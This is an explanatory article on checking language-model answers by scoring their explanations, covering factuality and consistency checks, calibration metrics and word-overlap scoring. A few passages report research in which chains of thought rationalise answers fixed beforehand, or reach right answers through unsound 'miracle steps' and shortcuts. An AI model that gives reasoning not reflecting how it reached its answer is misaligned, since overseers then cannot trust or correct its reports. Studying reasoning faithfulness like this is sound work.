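# Using a language model's explanations to check its answers

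## What it means to check an answer by its explanation

A language model that answers a question can also generate a text that justifies the answer. Researchers call this text an explanation, a rationale or, when it includes intermediate steps, a chain of thought. A person or a program can compare the claims in an explanation with a source text or with the answer itself, and score the explanation on the result. When nobody has an answer key, this score can be used to estimate whether the answer is right, with a higher score giving more reason to trust it.

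In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave a model of OpenAI's GPT-3 family a few short paragraphs and asked for the nationality of the photographer who made the artwork for "Crestfallen", a track on *Adore*. One paragraph credits the artwork to Yelena Yemchuk, and another describes her as Ukrainian. The model answered "Croatian" and explained that Yemchuk made the artwork and is a Croatian photographer. Someone who has never heard of her can find the error by checking that explanation against one sentence in the source.

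The mistake can be traced to the source text. The question comes from an adversarial version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a reader to combine two paragraphs. This version adds distractor paragraphs to the real ones, and one distractor describes a Johnny McDaid as a Croatian photographer. Every word of the false claim about Yemchuk therefore occurs somewhere in the source, so a score that only counts matching words can miss the error.

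### Answer first or explanation first

In the Yemchuk case the model committed itself to an answer and then explained it. This order is called predict-then-explain, and the reverse is explain-then-predict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the difference as two pairs of probabilities. Let x be the question with its source text, y the answer and z the explanation:

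- predict-then-explain draws y from p(y | x), then z from p(z | x, y);
- explain-then-predict draws z from p(z | x), then y from p(y | x, z).

Putting the explanation before the answer changes the text of the output only slightly. In one of Ye and Durrett's synthetic examples, the question is who hangs out with a student. When the answer comes first, the model outputs "Mary" and then explains that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. In the other order, it gives the same reason and then writes "the answer is Mary". A user can also get the answer-first order with two separate requests, as in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), where the model answers and a second message asks why it chose that answer.

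When the model gives its answer first, the explanation can't change it, though the worked explanations that Ye and Durrett put into the prompt could still influence it. The explanation can, however, reveal that the answer is wrong. If the source settles the question, a model defending a wrong answer has to misstate the source, contradict its own answer or evade the point. The model misstated the source about Yemchuk. It contradicted itself when asked where Mike DiNunno's basketball team is based. It answered "Cheshire Phoenix", which is the team's name, and its explanation then placed the Cheshire Phoenix in Ellesmere Port. A checker could recover the right answer from that explanation as well as spot the wrong one.

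When a model writes its explanation first, the answer depends on that explanation, so a false step can make the answer wrong. A checker that finds the false step has found a likely cause of the error. Reasoning models write in this order, and their explanation is the reasoning trace, the long working text before the final answer.

An explanation written before the answer may still be a justification after the fact, because the model may already have settled on the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can recover the final answer before the chain of thought begins, and calls this a pre-committed answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found the same for a reasoning model's decision whether to call an external tool, in some cases before the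 first token of reasoning. When they pushed the activations along the direction that encodes the decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often rationalised the new choice.

Whether a model explains before or after answering can affect its answers, but the better order differs between models. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) kept the instruction fixed and swapped only the order in two small models that take images as well as text. One task was to decide whether an image supports or contradicts a sentence. On the contradictions, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better with the answer first,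 scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4. After fine-tuning on explanations, both gaps shrank to three points or less.

Liang and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that explanations have no causal tie to the decision. It seems at least as natural to read it as a sign that they do, since an explanation can steer the answer only if it comes first. *Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) compared explanations written before and after the answer, using GPT-3.5, for the narrower purpose of estimating confidence. Those written before the answer were better at separating right answers from wrong ones on all five question sets.

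### Factual, consistent, faithful, right

An explanation is factual if the model's source text supports its statements. It is consistent if a reader would conclude from it the answer that the model gave. The Yemchuk explanation is not factual, but it is consistent, because "Croatian" would be the right answer if she were Croatian. Ye and Durrett also give an example of an explanation that is factual but not consistent. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, which match the source, but it answered Atzerodt even though those years make Johnson older.

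A right answer can come with an explanation that lacks one or both of these properties. Suppose the model had answered "Ukrainian", explaining that Johnny McDaid made the artwork and that he is Ukrainian. Both statements are false but the answer is right, so a strict checker would wrongly reject it. An explanation can also have both properties and support a wrong answer. If the question had been about McDaid himself and the model had relied on the planted paragraph, it would have given an answer that the dataset's makers had made up. Its explanation would still be consistent, and factual in the sense defined here, because factuality is judged against the source even where the source is wrong.

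*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A model might answer "Ukrainian" because the surname looks Ukrainian and then cite the correct sentence from the source. The answer is right, and the explanation is factual and consistent but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also notes that objectively correct explanations can be unfaithful. If the model really did attach McDaid's nationality to Yemchuk, its false explanation is faithful because it reflects that mistake.

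Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), existing tests examine only a model's outputs and so measure its self-consistency. Sun (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

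An explanation can help a user check an answer even when it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system decided, but a user who trusts only the outputs with highlighted content words will do better. Jacovi and Goldberg meant this as a warning against inferring faithfulness from usefulness, but the example also shows that a score based on explanations can be useful without faithfulness, as long as it correlates with correctness. Someone has to measure that correlation, and measure it again when the model or the task changes.

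Checkers approximate different properties. The overlap score, which takes the least compute, is the share of an explanation's words that also occur in the source text, and it is a crude substitute for factuality. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. It tests factuality by checking whether the explanation follows from the source, and consistency by checking whether the answer follows from the explanation. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess an explanation or an answer. Some methods use the wording and length of a reasoning trace rather than the truth of its claims, while others sample many explanations of one question and measure how well they agree. A calibrator is a small model, trained on labelled examples, that turns such scores into a probability that the answer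 is right.

### A probability or a decision

A score can be used to estimate the probability that an answer is right, or to make a decision about it. Calibration aims to make confidence match accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Verification uses the score to decide whether to reject a particular answer, abstain or choose another.

Ye and Durrett used explanations for both rejection and abstention. On their synthetic questions, where simple rules could establish whether an explanation was factual, they went down the model's five most probable answers, rejecting each one until they reached one with a factual explanation. On the HotpotQA questions, they used explanations to adjust the model's confidence so that it could decline doubtful questions, which is called selective prediction. In the standard form, which *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*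 (2025) describes, the model answers if its confidence meets a threshold and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers.

Ye and Durrett use the word "calibrator" loosely for their trained add-on. They evaluate it by accuracy and by how well it ranks the answers, and neither measure depends on whether answers scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) recommend treating ranking and calibration as separate tasks. They consider ranking the core problem because effective methods already exist for converting a good ranking into probabilities.

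### Three measures on six answers

The table lists six hypothetical answers, three right and three wrong, in order of confidence. The last column gives the model's accuracy if it answers only the questions in that row and the rows above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.8 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.6 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 |
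| 0.4 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.2 | wrong | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed in bins. With two bins, split at 0.5, the upper bin holds four answers with a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of zero. The lower bin holds two answers with a mean confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy of zero, a gap of 0.3. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers gives (4/6 × 0) + (2/6 × 0.3) = 0.10. (The formula in Becker and Soatto's appendix divides by the number of bins where it should divide by the number of answers, evidently a slip.)

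ECE depends on the number of bins. With ten bins, each of the six answers falls into its own bin, and the same data give an ECE of 0.33. A model that gave all six answers a confidence of 0.5 would also have an ECE of exactly zero, but those confidences would not help a user decide which answers to believe.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right and three wrong answers make nine right-wrong pairs. Only one pair is out of order, with the right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance level is 0.5.

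Coverage-accuracy AUC is the average accuracy over all shares of questions answered, taking the most confident answers first. For a finite set, it is the mean of the table's last column, here 0.75. Much of the literature plots the error rate instead and reports the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes AURC as a plain mean of the same kind. AURC equals one minus the coverage-accuracy AUC, so lower is better. Becker and Soatto plot accuracy but still call the result AURC, so their numbers are not directly comparable with AURC based on error rates.

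Halving all six confidences does not change AUROC or coverage-accuracy AUC, because the order of the answers stays the same. ECE with two bins doubles to 0.20.

### The ceiling on coverage-accuracy AUC

Coverage-accuracy AUC depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the checker. If the confidence values are random, the answered questions are a random sample at every coverage, so the accuracy at each coverage, and therefore the area, is about equal to the model's accuracy on all questions. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this baseline, expressed as a constant error rate.

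Now let the ordering be perfect, with every right answer ahead of every wrong one. Accuracy is 1 until the right answers run out, at coverage a. Beyond that point the number of right answers stays fixed while coverage c grows, so accuracy is a/c. The area is the sum of the two stretches:

AUC = a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a − a ln a = a(1 − ln a)

Geifman and colleagues derived the same limit in terms of the error rate r. They showed that the smallest possible area under the risk-coverage curve is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is an approximation for large sets, so for the six answers above it puts the limit at 0.85, while the exact limit is 0.81.

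Ye and Durrett had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, explain before answering the adversarial HotpotQA questions, and it answered about 58% of them correctly. With a = 0.58, the ceiling is 0.58 × 1.545, or about 0.90. An explanation score can therefore raise the result on those answers from 0.58 to at most about 0.90, so a gain of four or five points is a larger share of the possible improvement than it looks on a scale from 0 to 100.

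The same arithmetic can make comparisons between models misleading. In Becker and Soatto's experiments, GPT-3.5 answered 46% of the law questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 92% of the physics questions correctly. A perfect checker of GPT-3.5's law answers would score about 0.82, while a random checker of GPT-4's physics answers would score about 0.92. Becker and Soatto give 1.0 as the best possible score, but a checker can reach it only if the model makes no mistakes.

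Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on accuracy by subtracting the best achievable area, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several later demonstrations that the remainder still varies with accuracy. AUROC can reach 1.0 at any accuracy, provided the set contains at least one right and one wrong answer. However, it does not reflect how many of the answers are wrong, so a user choosing a threshold also needs the accuracy at each coverage.

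## How often a bad explanation accompanies a wrong answer

Checking an answer by its explanation works only if flawed explanations accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Ye and Durrett measured this in 2022 on three datasets, with 250 test questions from each.

The researchers built one of the datasets, SYNTH, from templates. Each puzzle has eight short sentences that form four pairs, such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student". The pairs combine two verbs with two professions, which vary from puzzle to puzzle. In the puzzle with Mary and Danielle, two people are students and two people hang out with someone, but only Mary hangs out with a student. The names are random, so a model has to find the answer in the text rather than recall it from training.

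The adversarial HotpotQA set gives the model two real paragraphs and two altered ones for each question. E-SNLI asks whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. For example, a woman in a wheelchair following a toddler may not be related to him, so her presence doesn't establish whether he is near his grandmother, and the answer is neither.

The models were OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, and three from OpenAI: the original GPT-3, InstructGPT and the stronger text-davinci-002. On SYNTH the explanations followed a fixed pattern, so a program could label them for all four models. It counted an explanation as factual if both of its statements appeared word for word in the source. It counted an explanation as consistent if the explanation used the verb and profession in the question and named the person the model had given as its answer.

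Ye and Durrett read InstructGPT's explanations for the other two datasets themselves. They both labelled 100 HotpotQA explanations for factuality, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They judged E-SNLI explanations only for consistency, because many of these rely on common knowledge that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

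### From percentages to counts

In Ye and Durrett's test on HotpotQA, InstructGPT gave its explanation first and got 155 of 250 answers right (62.0%). (The 58% given earlier is its average over five prompts, including this one.) Of its explanations, 199 (79.6%) were factual. In 200 cases (80.0%), either the answer was right and the explanation factual, or the answer was wrong and the explanation nonfactual. Ye and Durrett published the percentages, and the counts are calculated from them.

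Let a be the number of right answers with factual explanations. Then:

- right answers with nonfactual explanations: 155 − a
- wrong answers with factual explanations: 199 − a
- wrong answers with nonfactual explanations: 250 − a − (155 − a) − (199 − a) = a − 104

The two matching groups add up to 200, so a + (a − 104) = 200 and a = 152.

| | Factual | Nonfactual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 152 | 3 | 155 |
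| Wrong answer | 47 | 48 | 95 |
| Total | 199 | 51 | 250 |

Of the 51 answers with a nonfactual explanation, 48 were wrong, so rejecting all 51 would have discarded only 3 right answers. In one of these failures, InstructGPT said that a manga series had 64 chapters, a number that belonged to a different title in an altered paragraph. But even a perfect factuality check would have caught only 48 of the 95 errors. Answers were right 62% of the time overall and 76% of the time when the explanation was factual.

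The same algebra works for consistency. There were 228 consistent explanations, and in 171 cases either the answer was right and the explanation consistent, or the answer was wrong and the explanation inconsistent. So 152 right answers had consistent explanations and 3 had inconsistent ones, while 76 wrong answers had consistent explanations and 19 had inconsistent ones. A perfect consistency check would therefore flag only 19 of the 95 errors. Using both checks would still miss at least 28 errors, because 47 wrong answers had factual explanations and at most 19 of those explanations were inconsistent.

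The next table gives results for both orders of generation on the two question-answering sets. The published figure for factuality on SYNTH with the explanation first doesn't correspond to a whole number of answers, so that row could be off by about one answer.

| InstructGPT on | Flaw | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, explanation first | nonfactual | 3 of 155 | 48 of 95 |
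| | inconsistent | 3 of 155 | 19 of 95 |
| HotpotQA, answer first | nonfactual | 9 of 135 | 68 of 115 |
| | inconsistent | 6 of 135 | 39 of 115 |
| SYNTH, answer first | nonfactual | 17 of 137 | 104 of 113 |
| | inconsistent | 3 of 137 | 9 of 113 |
| SYNTH, explanation first | nonfactual | 24 of 146 | 44 of 104 |
| | inconsistent | 31 of 146 | 57 of 104 |

Factuality was usually the better signal of a wrong answer. It worked best on SYNTH when the model answered before explaining, where 92% of the errors came with nonfactual explanations. It also worked well for the strongest model, text-davinci-002, which was right about 82% of the time in the same setting. Roughly 39 of its 46 errors came with nonfactual explanations.

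When InstructGPT explained before answering, checking whether its explanations were factual caught fewer than half of its errors on SYNTH. In the example above, the other student is Kevin, and Christopher agrees with him. A model that starts with "Kevin is a student" can add that Christopher agrees with Kevin, which is true but doesn't answer who hangs out with a student. It can also falsely claim that Christopher hangs out with Kevin, which a factuality check would catch.

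Ye and Durrett also swapped the two halves of the explanation, so that it began with "Mary hangs out with Danielle". InstructGPT's explanations then stuck to the question, and their consistency rose from 64.8% to 97.6%. Factuality now matched correctness in 97.2% of cases, up from 66.5%. This is expected when nearly all explanations are consistent, because in SYNTH an explanation that is both factual and consistent can only support the right answer. However, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.6%, so a prompt that makes explanations easier to check may not produce the best answers.

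On E-SNLI, checking whether explanations were consistent with their answers was almost no help in finding errors. InstructGPT's explanations were consistent in 98.8% of cases, so only three of the 250 were inconsistent. Even if all three had accompanied wrong answers, the check would have caught only 3 of 95 errors. The task has only three possible answers, and the model can easily write a sentence in support of any of them. For example, it was told that two construction workers were talking in a truck, and it accepted that two people were outside a truck. Its explanation was false but consistent with that answer: "because two people are outside a truck".

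### Rejecting answers on SYNTH

Because the link was strong on SYNTH, Ye and Durrett could use explanations to correct answers as well as to doubt them. When they took the first of InstructGPT's five most probable answers that had a factual explanation, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. For comparison, two smaller language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, stayed at or below 50% after fine-tuning on 16 examples.

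This shows what a perfect factuality check can do when wrong answers nearly always come with a false statement. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary text, because the check looked for exact matches between sentences in an artificial world. One of the worked explanations for HotpotQA states that Keith Murdoch was born in 1885. The source gives only his full name followed by "12 August 1885" in brackets, so exact matching would reject a true statement. Ye and Durrett had to count shared words instead for HotpotQA.

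The HotpotQA result, 3 right answers among 51 with nonfactual explanations, also depends on how Ye and Durrett chose the questions to include plenty of errors. They ran the model on 1,000 questions without explanations, then drew 125 that it had answered correctly and 125 that it had not. Nonfactual explanations accompanied 1.9% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for a model that was right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers would include about 18 right and 25 wrong ones with nonfactual explanations. About 42% of the answers rejected for nonfactual explanations would then be right, compared with 6% in the original data.

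### Right answers with faulty reasoning in newer models

The four models from 2022 are obsolete, and newer ones write longer explanations, which leaves more room for mistakes that don't change the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the HotpotQA annotation. It uses step-by-step explanations from ten models, mostly open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, and people labeled every step in 437 of these explanations. The paper calls a step "faithful" if the source supports it, which is what "factual" means here. On questions that require combining several passages, 51.6% of the explanations with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer.

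That is far from 3 in 51, but the two figures aren't comparable. Pham and colleagues picked explanations on which three model judges had disagreed, so their sample probably contains few fabrications blatant enough for every judge to spot. They also count a step as unsupported if it uses outside knowledge. A model that adds a true fact from memory breaks this rule, even though its answer is no less likely to be right, and larger models have more such facts to add.

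In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models on harder questions. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions that current systems still often get wrong. They labelled the first false step in each solution, drawing on physicists' annotations, a debate between two language models and a final ruling by the lead author.

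| | No false step | At least one false step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 | 154 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| Total | 130 | 107 | 237 |

A false step accompanied a right answer in 22% of cases. Most of these errors were harmless: eight were in a line of thought that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't change the conclusion. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. One model correctly said that fitting a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency, but justified this by discussing the amplitude instead.

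The labels behind these counts are not fully reliable. In 79.3% of the cases that both covered, the physicists and the debating models agreed on whether the solution contained an error. The lead author set the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error. The annotators also had the reference answers, which could have made them less likely to notice small errors in solutions with the right answer.

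Slips that don't change the answer are common on easier problems too. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generated engineering problems from 150 templates and used a program to recompute the arithmetic that eleven models showed. The program flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of right answers, depending on the model. An expert reviewed 189 of the flags and found that 171 were real slips. The range partly reflects how much work each model shows, since the model with the highest rate also showed the most calculations.

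These rates matter most when a model is nearly always right. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% for final answers in the same test, and the program flagged 14.3% of the model's right answers. A user who rejected every flagged answer would have discarded mostly right ones. Their share would have been more than 80% even if the program had also flagged every answer that was not fully right.

A model can also already have the right answer and give reasoning that does not establish it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at solutions in which a small mathematics model jumped to the correct result with no valid derivation. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of the problems where a right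 answer came with some other flaw. They suspect the model memorised answers during training, which SYNTH prevents by using random names.

Larger models reach right answers through unsound reasoning less often, but they still do it. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which the small model's right answers had all rested on unsound reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had unsound reasoning, as did 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers chose the questions to provoke this problem, so the rates don't apply to mathematics in general.

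### Wrong answers that look sound

In the physics study, all 83 wrong answers came with a false step. This is almost true by definition, since a complete derivation that ends in a wrong answer must contain an error. A reader may still miss it. When Yeadon and colleagues had other models read the solutions without the reference answer, the two best readers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5, each judged about one in six of the wrong solutions to be error-free. The most lenient reader did so for almost two thirds.

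A solution can be mostly correct and still reach a wrong answer. Gull and colleagues found that wrong answers from the four weakest models they tested contained between 46% and 59% of the correct intermediate values, where chance would account for at most 17.5%. Experts traced most of the wrong answers to calculation errors. A score that averages over a whole explanation could therefore rate such a solution quite highly, even though a single bad line made its answer wrong.

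Early errors are a stronger sign that the final answer is wrong. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared the conclusion of a reasoning model's first step with the correct answer, and found that when the first step was wrong, the final answer usually was too. The models corrected themselves later in the trace less often than people commonly assume.

### Whether the link has weakened

The share of flawed explanations that accompany right answers rises with a model's accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare models from 2022 and 2026. A fairer measure is how much more common flawed explanations are among wrong answers than among right ones, because this does not depend directly on accuracy.

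Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a different kind of flaw in the solutions of several recent models. They examined 3,528 solutions to competition and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and checked whether the model had used a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching through numbers, instead of the derivation the problem called for. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers relied on a shortcut. The rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the published totals by the same kind of subtraction as before.

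| Study and model | Flaw | Among right answers | Among wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Durrett, HotpotQA, explanation first | nonfactual | 2% | 51% | 26 |
| Ye and Durrett, SYNTH, answer first | nonfactual | 12% | 92% | 7.4 |
| Yeadon and colleagues, three models | false step | 16% | 100% | 6.4 |
| Ren and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | shortcut | 8% | 19% | 2.3 |
| Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | shortcut | 21% | 23% | 1.1 |
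| Ren and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | shortcut | 21% | 21% | 1.0 |

For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, knowing that the model took a shortcut barely helps predict whether its answer is right. One reason is that a shortcut need not contain a false statement. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six that multiplied to the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure to show the intended reasoning, which may be fair in an exam, but the explanation is excellent evidence for the answer because a number has only one factorisation into primes.

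The shortcut labels are also noisy, which would make any real difference between right and wrong answers harder to see. A panel of language models produced them, and its labels matched experts' on about 75% of solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. But experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions they checked. With the same error rates, the panel would overcount if the true share were below about 30%, so the figures for the better models could be too high.

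For false statements, there is little evidence of a weaker link. The ratio of 6.4 on physics is close to the 7.4 on SYNTH. It is far below the 26 on HotpotQA, but the HotpotQA figure is based on only three right answers with nonfactual explanations, and three more would have halved it. None of these recent studies tested current models on the 2022 questions, so they can't separate a change in the models from the change in tasks and in what counts as a flaw.

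How much a checker gains from finding just any flaw has changed. Of the 107 physics solutions with a false step, 83 had a wrong answer. If a checker could have ignored the 22 errors that did not affect a right conclusion, while still catching every error in the wrong solutions, 83 of the 85 solutions it flagged would have had a wrong answer.

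## Word overlap as a score for explanations

For text without SYNTH's fixed wording, Ye and Durrett replaced exact matching with the overlap score, which gives partial credit. They knew an entailment model could do this too, but they wanted a method that treated the language model as a black box and needed very little data.

### The formula

Each HotpotQA question comes with four paragraphs, and a typical explanation has two sentences. Let E be the words of one explanation sentence and P the words of one paragraph. The score of the sentence is

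V(E) = max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E|

In other words, the checker compares the sentence with each paragraph in turn and keeps the largest share of matching words. The score of the whole explanation is that of its worst sentence:

V(explanation) = min over E of V(E)

Taking the maximum means that one paragraph has to support the whole statement, so a claim about Yemchuk gets no extra credit for a word that occurs only in the paragraph about McDaid. Taking the minimum means that a true sentence can't make up for a false one, as it could if the checker averaged their scores.

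In E-SNLI the source is a single sentence, the premise, and Ye and Durrett score the explanation as one unit, so the score needs no maximum or minimum and reduces to |E ∩ P| / |E|. They concede that these explanations "do not really involve a concept of factuality". For example, one premise describes a person in black who is bowling, and the question is whether the person is a girl. The right answer is "neither", because "not every person is a girl". Only two of those six words, "person" and "a", occur in the premise, so this sound explanation scores 0.33, lower than the 0.50 for the false claim about the construction workers, "two people are outside a truck".

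On E-SNLI, then, the score measures how closely an explanation follows the wording of the premise. A low score might still be a sign that the label is "neither", because an explanation for "neither" often has to mention something that the premise leaves open, which brings in new words.

### One word in the photographer example

In the Yemchuk case, the score depends on the exact wording of the source. The paragraph about "Crestfallen" names the album and says the single's artwork "is by Yelena Yemchuk". The other three paragraphs, about Yemchuk, McDaid and the French photographer Arnljot Berg, all contain the words "professional photographer, painter and film director". The table gives scores for the model's two sentences and a corrected version of the second. The scoring ignores capitals, punctuation, possessive endings and the opening words "First" and "Second".

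| Explanation sentence | Words in the best paragraph | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crestfallen's artwork is done by Yelena Yemchuk | 6 of 7 (not "done") | 0.86 |
| Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer | 4 of 5 (not "Croatian") | 0.80 |
| Yelena Yemchuk is Ukrainian photographer | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

The false explanation scores min(0.86, 0.80) = 0.80, and the true one scores min(0.86, 1.00) = 0.86. The one word that differs between them lowers the false explanation's second value from 1.00 to 0.80, but the final scores differ by only 0.06 because the harmless word "done" limits the true explanation to 0.86.

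Even this gap depends on choices unrelated to truth. If the checker pools the four paragraphs, "Croatian" has a match in McDaid's paragraph and both explanations score 0.86. If it treats "Crestfallen's" as one word, that word no longer matches "Crestfallen", the first sentence drops to 5 of 7, and both explanations score 0.71.

### A perfect score for a false statement

Applying the overlap score to SYNTH shows why Ye and Durrett used exact matching there. In one puzzle, the question is who punches a typist. The source includes "James punches Jonathan", "Jonathan is a tailor", "Richard punches Daniel" and "Daniel is a typist", so the answer is Richard. The model answered "James" and explained that Jonathan is a typist and James punches Jonathan.

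The false statement "Jonathan is a typist" scores 1.0 because all four of its words occur in the puzzle. The true statement about the punch and the correct explanation for Richard also score 1.0. Any explanation built from the puzzle's own names, verbs and professions gets the same score, so the score can't be used to tell true ones from false ones.

Splitting the source into sentences helps here. The closest matches for "Jonathan is a typist" are then "Jonathan is a tailor" and "Daniel is a typist", which each share three of its four words. The false explanation's score drops to 0.75, while the correct one's stays at 1.0.

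But the same split fails on the photographer example. The name of the track is in one sentence and the credit for its artwork is in the next, so the score of the true statement that combines them drops to 5 of 7. Both explanations then score 0.71. Comparing each statement with pairs of neighbouring sentences doesn't solve the problem either, because "Jonathan is a tailor" is next to "Christopher is a typist" in the puzzle, and together they contain every word of the false claim.

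### Where the score goes wrong

The next table applies the formula to short statements, some from Ye and Durrett's examples and some made up to isolate a particular weakness.

| Weakness | Statement | Supported by the source? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores who did what | Jonathan punches James | no | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Barely registers negation | Yelena Yemchuk is not a Ukrainian photographer | no | 6/7 = 0.86 |
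| Dilutes the decisive word | Yelena Yemchuk is a Croatian professional photographer, painter and film director | no | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Rewards irrelevant copying | Arnljot Berg is a French professional photographer, painter and film director | yes, but beside the point | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| Punishes paraphrase | Yōko Shōji's most famous manga is *Seito Shokun!* | yes ("best known for writing") | 6/8 = 0.75 |
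| Punishes background knowledge | Not every person is a girl | true, but not from the source | 2/6 = 0.33 |

A sentence of n words with one false word scores (n − 1)/n if everything else matches, so a false word matters less in a longer sentence. In the photographer example, the false sentence stops affecting the result once it reaches seven words, because it then scores at least as high as the sentence before it, which scores 0.86. The model could have reached that length just by copying more of Yemchuk's job description. Adding "not" to the true sentence, so that it denies she is Ukrainian, also produces seven words and a score of 0.86. The explanation with "not" would therefore score the same as the one without it.

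A false statement can even score higher than a true one. The true statement that "Keith Murdoch was born in 1885" matches 4 of 6 words, for a score of 0.67, because the paragraph about him lacks the words "born" and "in". If the explanation had said 1935, the year he established a news agency, the paragraph about the agency would have matched every word except "born", for a score of 0.83. If it had given the year of his death, it would have scored 0.67, the same as the true statement.

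The score also doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't detect when an explanation is inconsistent with the answer. For example, InstructGPT gave the correct birth years for Atzerodt and Johnson but named the wrong man as older. Its explanation got the same score it would have got with the right answer.

Longer explanations are also more likely to score low even when every sentence is true, because the formula takes the minimum over all sentences. If one true sentence in ten scores badly because of its wording, independently of the others, an explanation with two true sentences has a 19% chance of a low score, and one with twenty has an 88% chance. A modern reasoning trace may have hundreds of sentences, including remarks such as "let me check that again" that have no counterpart in any source. Without changes, the formula would mostly pick out the sentence with the least familiar wording.

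### How a weak signal can still help

Ye and Durrett call overlap "a weak signal of explanation correctness". It is too weak to justify rejecting a single answer, but it can improve the ranking of many answers if false explanations score lower on average.

One reason to expect this on the adversarial HotpotQA questions is that the altered paragraphs repeat the wording of the real ones with different names and details. A model that attaches a detail to the wrong person therefore tends to combine words from two paragraphs, and no single paragraph contains them all. The false word lowers the explanation's score slightly, but differences in phrasing add noise to the scores of both true and false explanations.

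To see how far a small difference goes, suppose that factual explanations score 0.06 higher on average than nonfactual ones, which is the gap in the photographer example. Suppose also that both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. The chance that a random factual explanation outscores a random nonfactual one is then

AUROC = Φ(0.06 / (0.15 × √2)) ≈ 0.61

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A checker with an AUROC of 0.61 would get nearly four in ten such comparisons wrong, but it would still do better than chance. A calibrator can add this information to the model's own confidence, and Ye and Durrett found that doing so improved their results.

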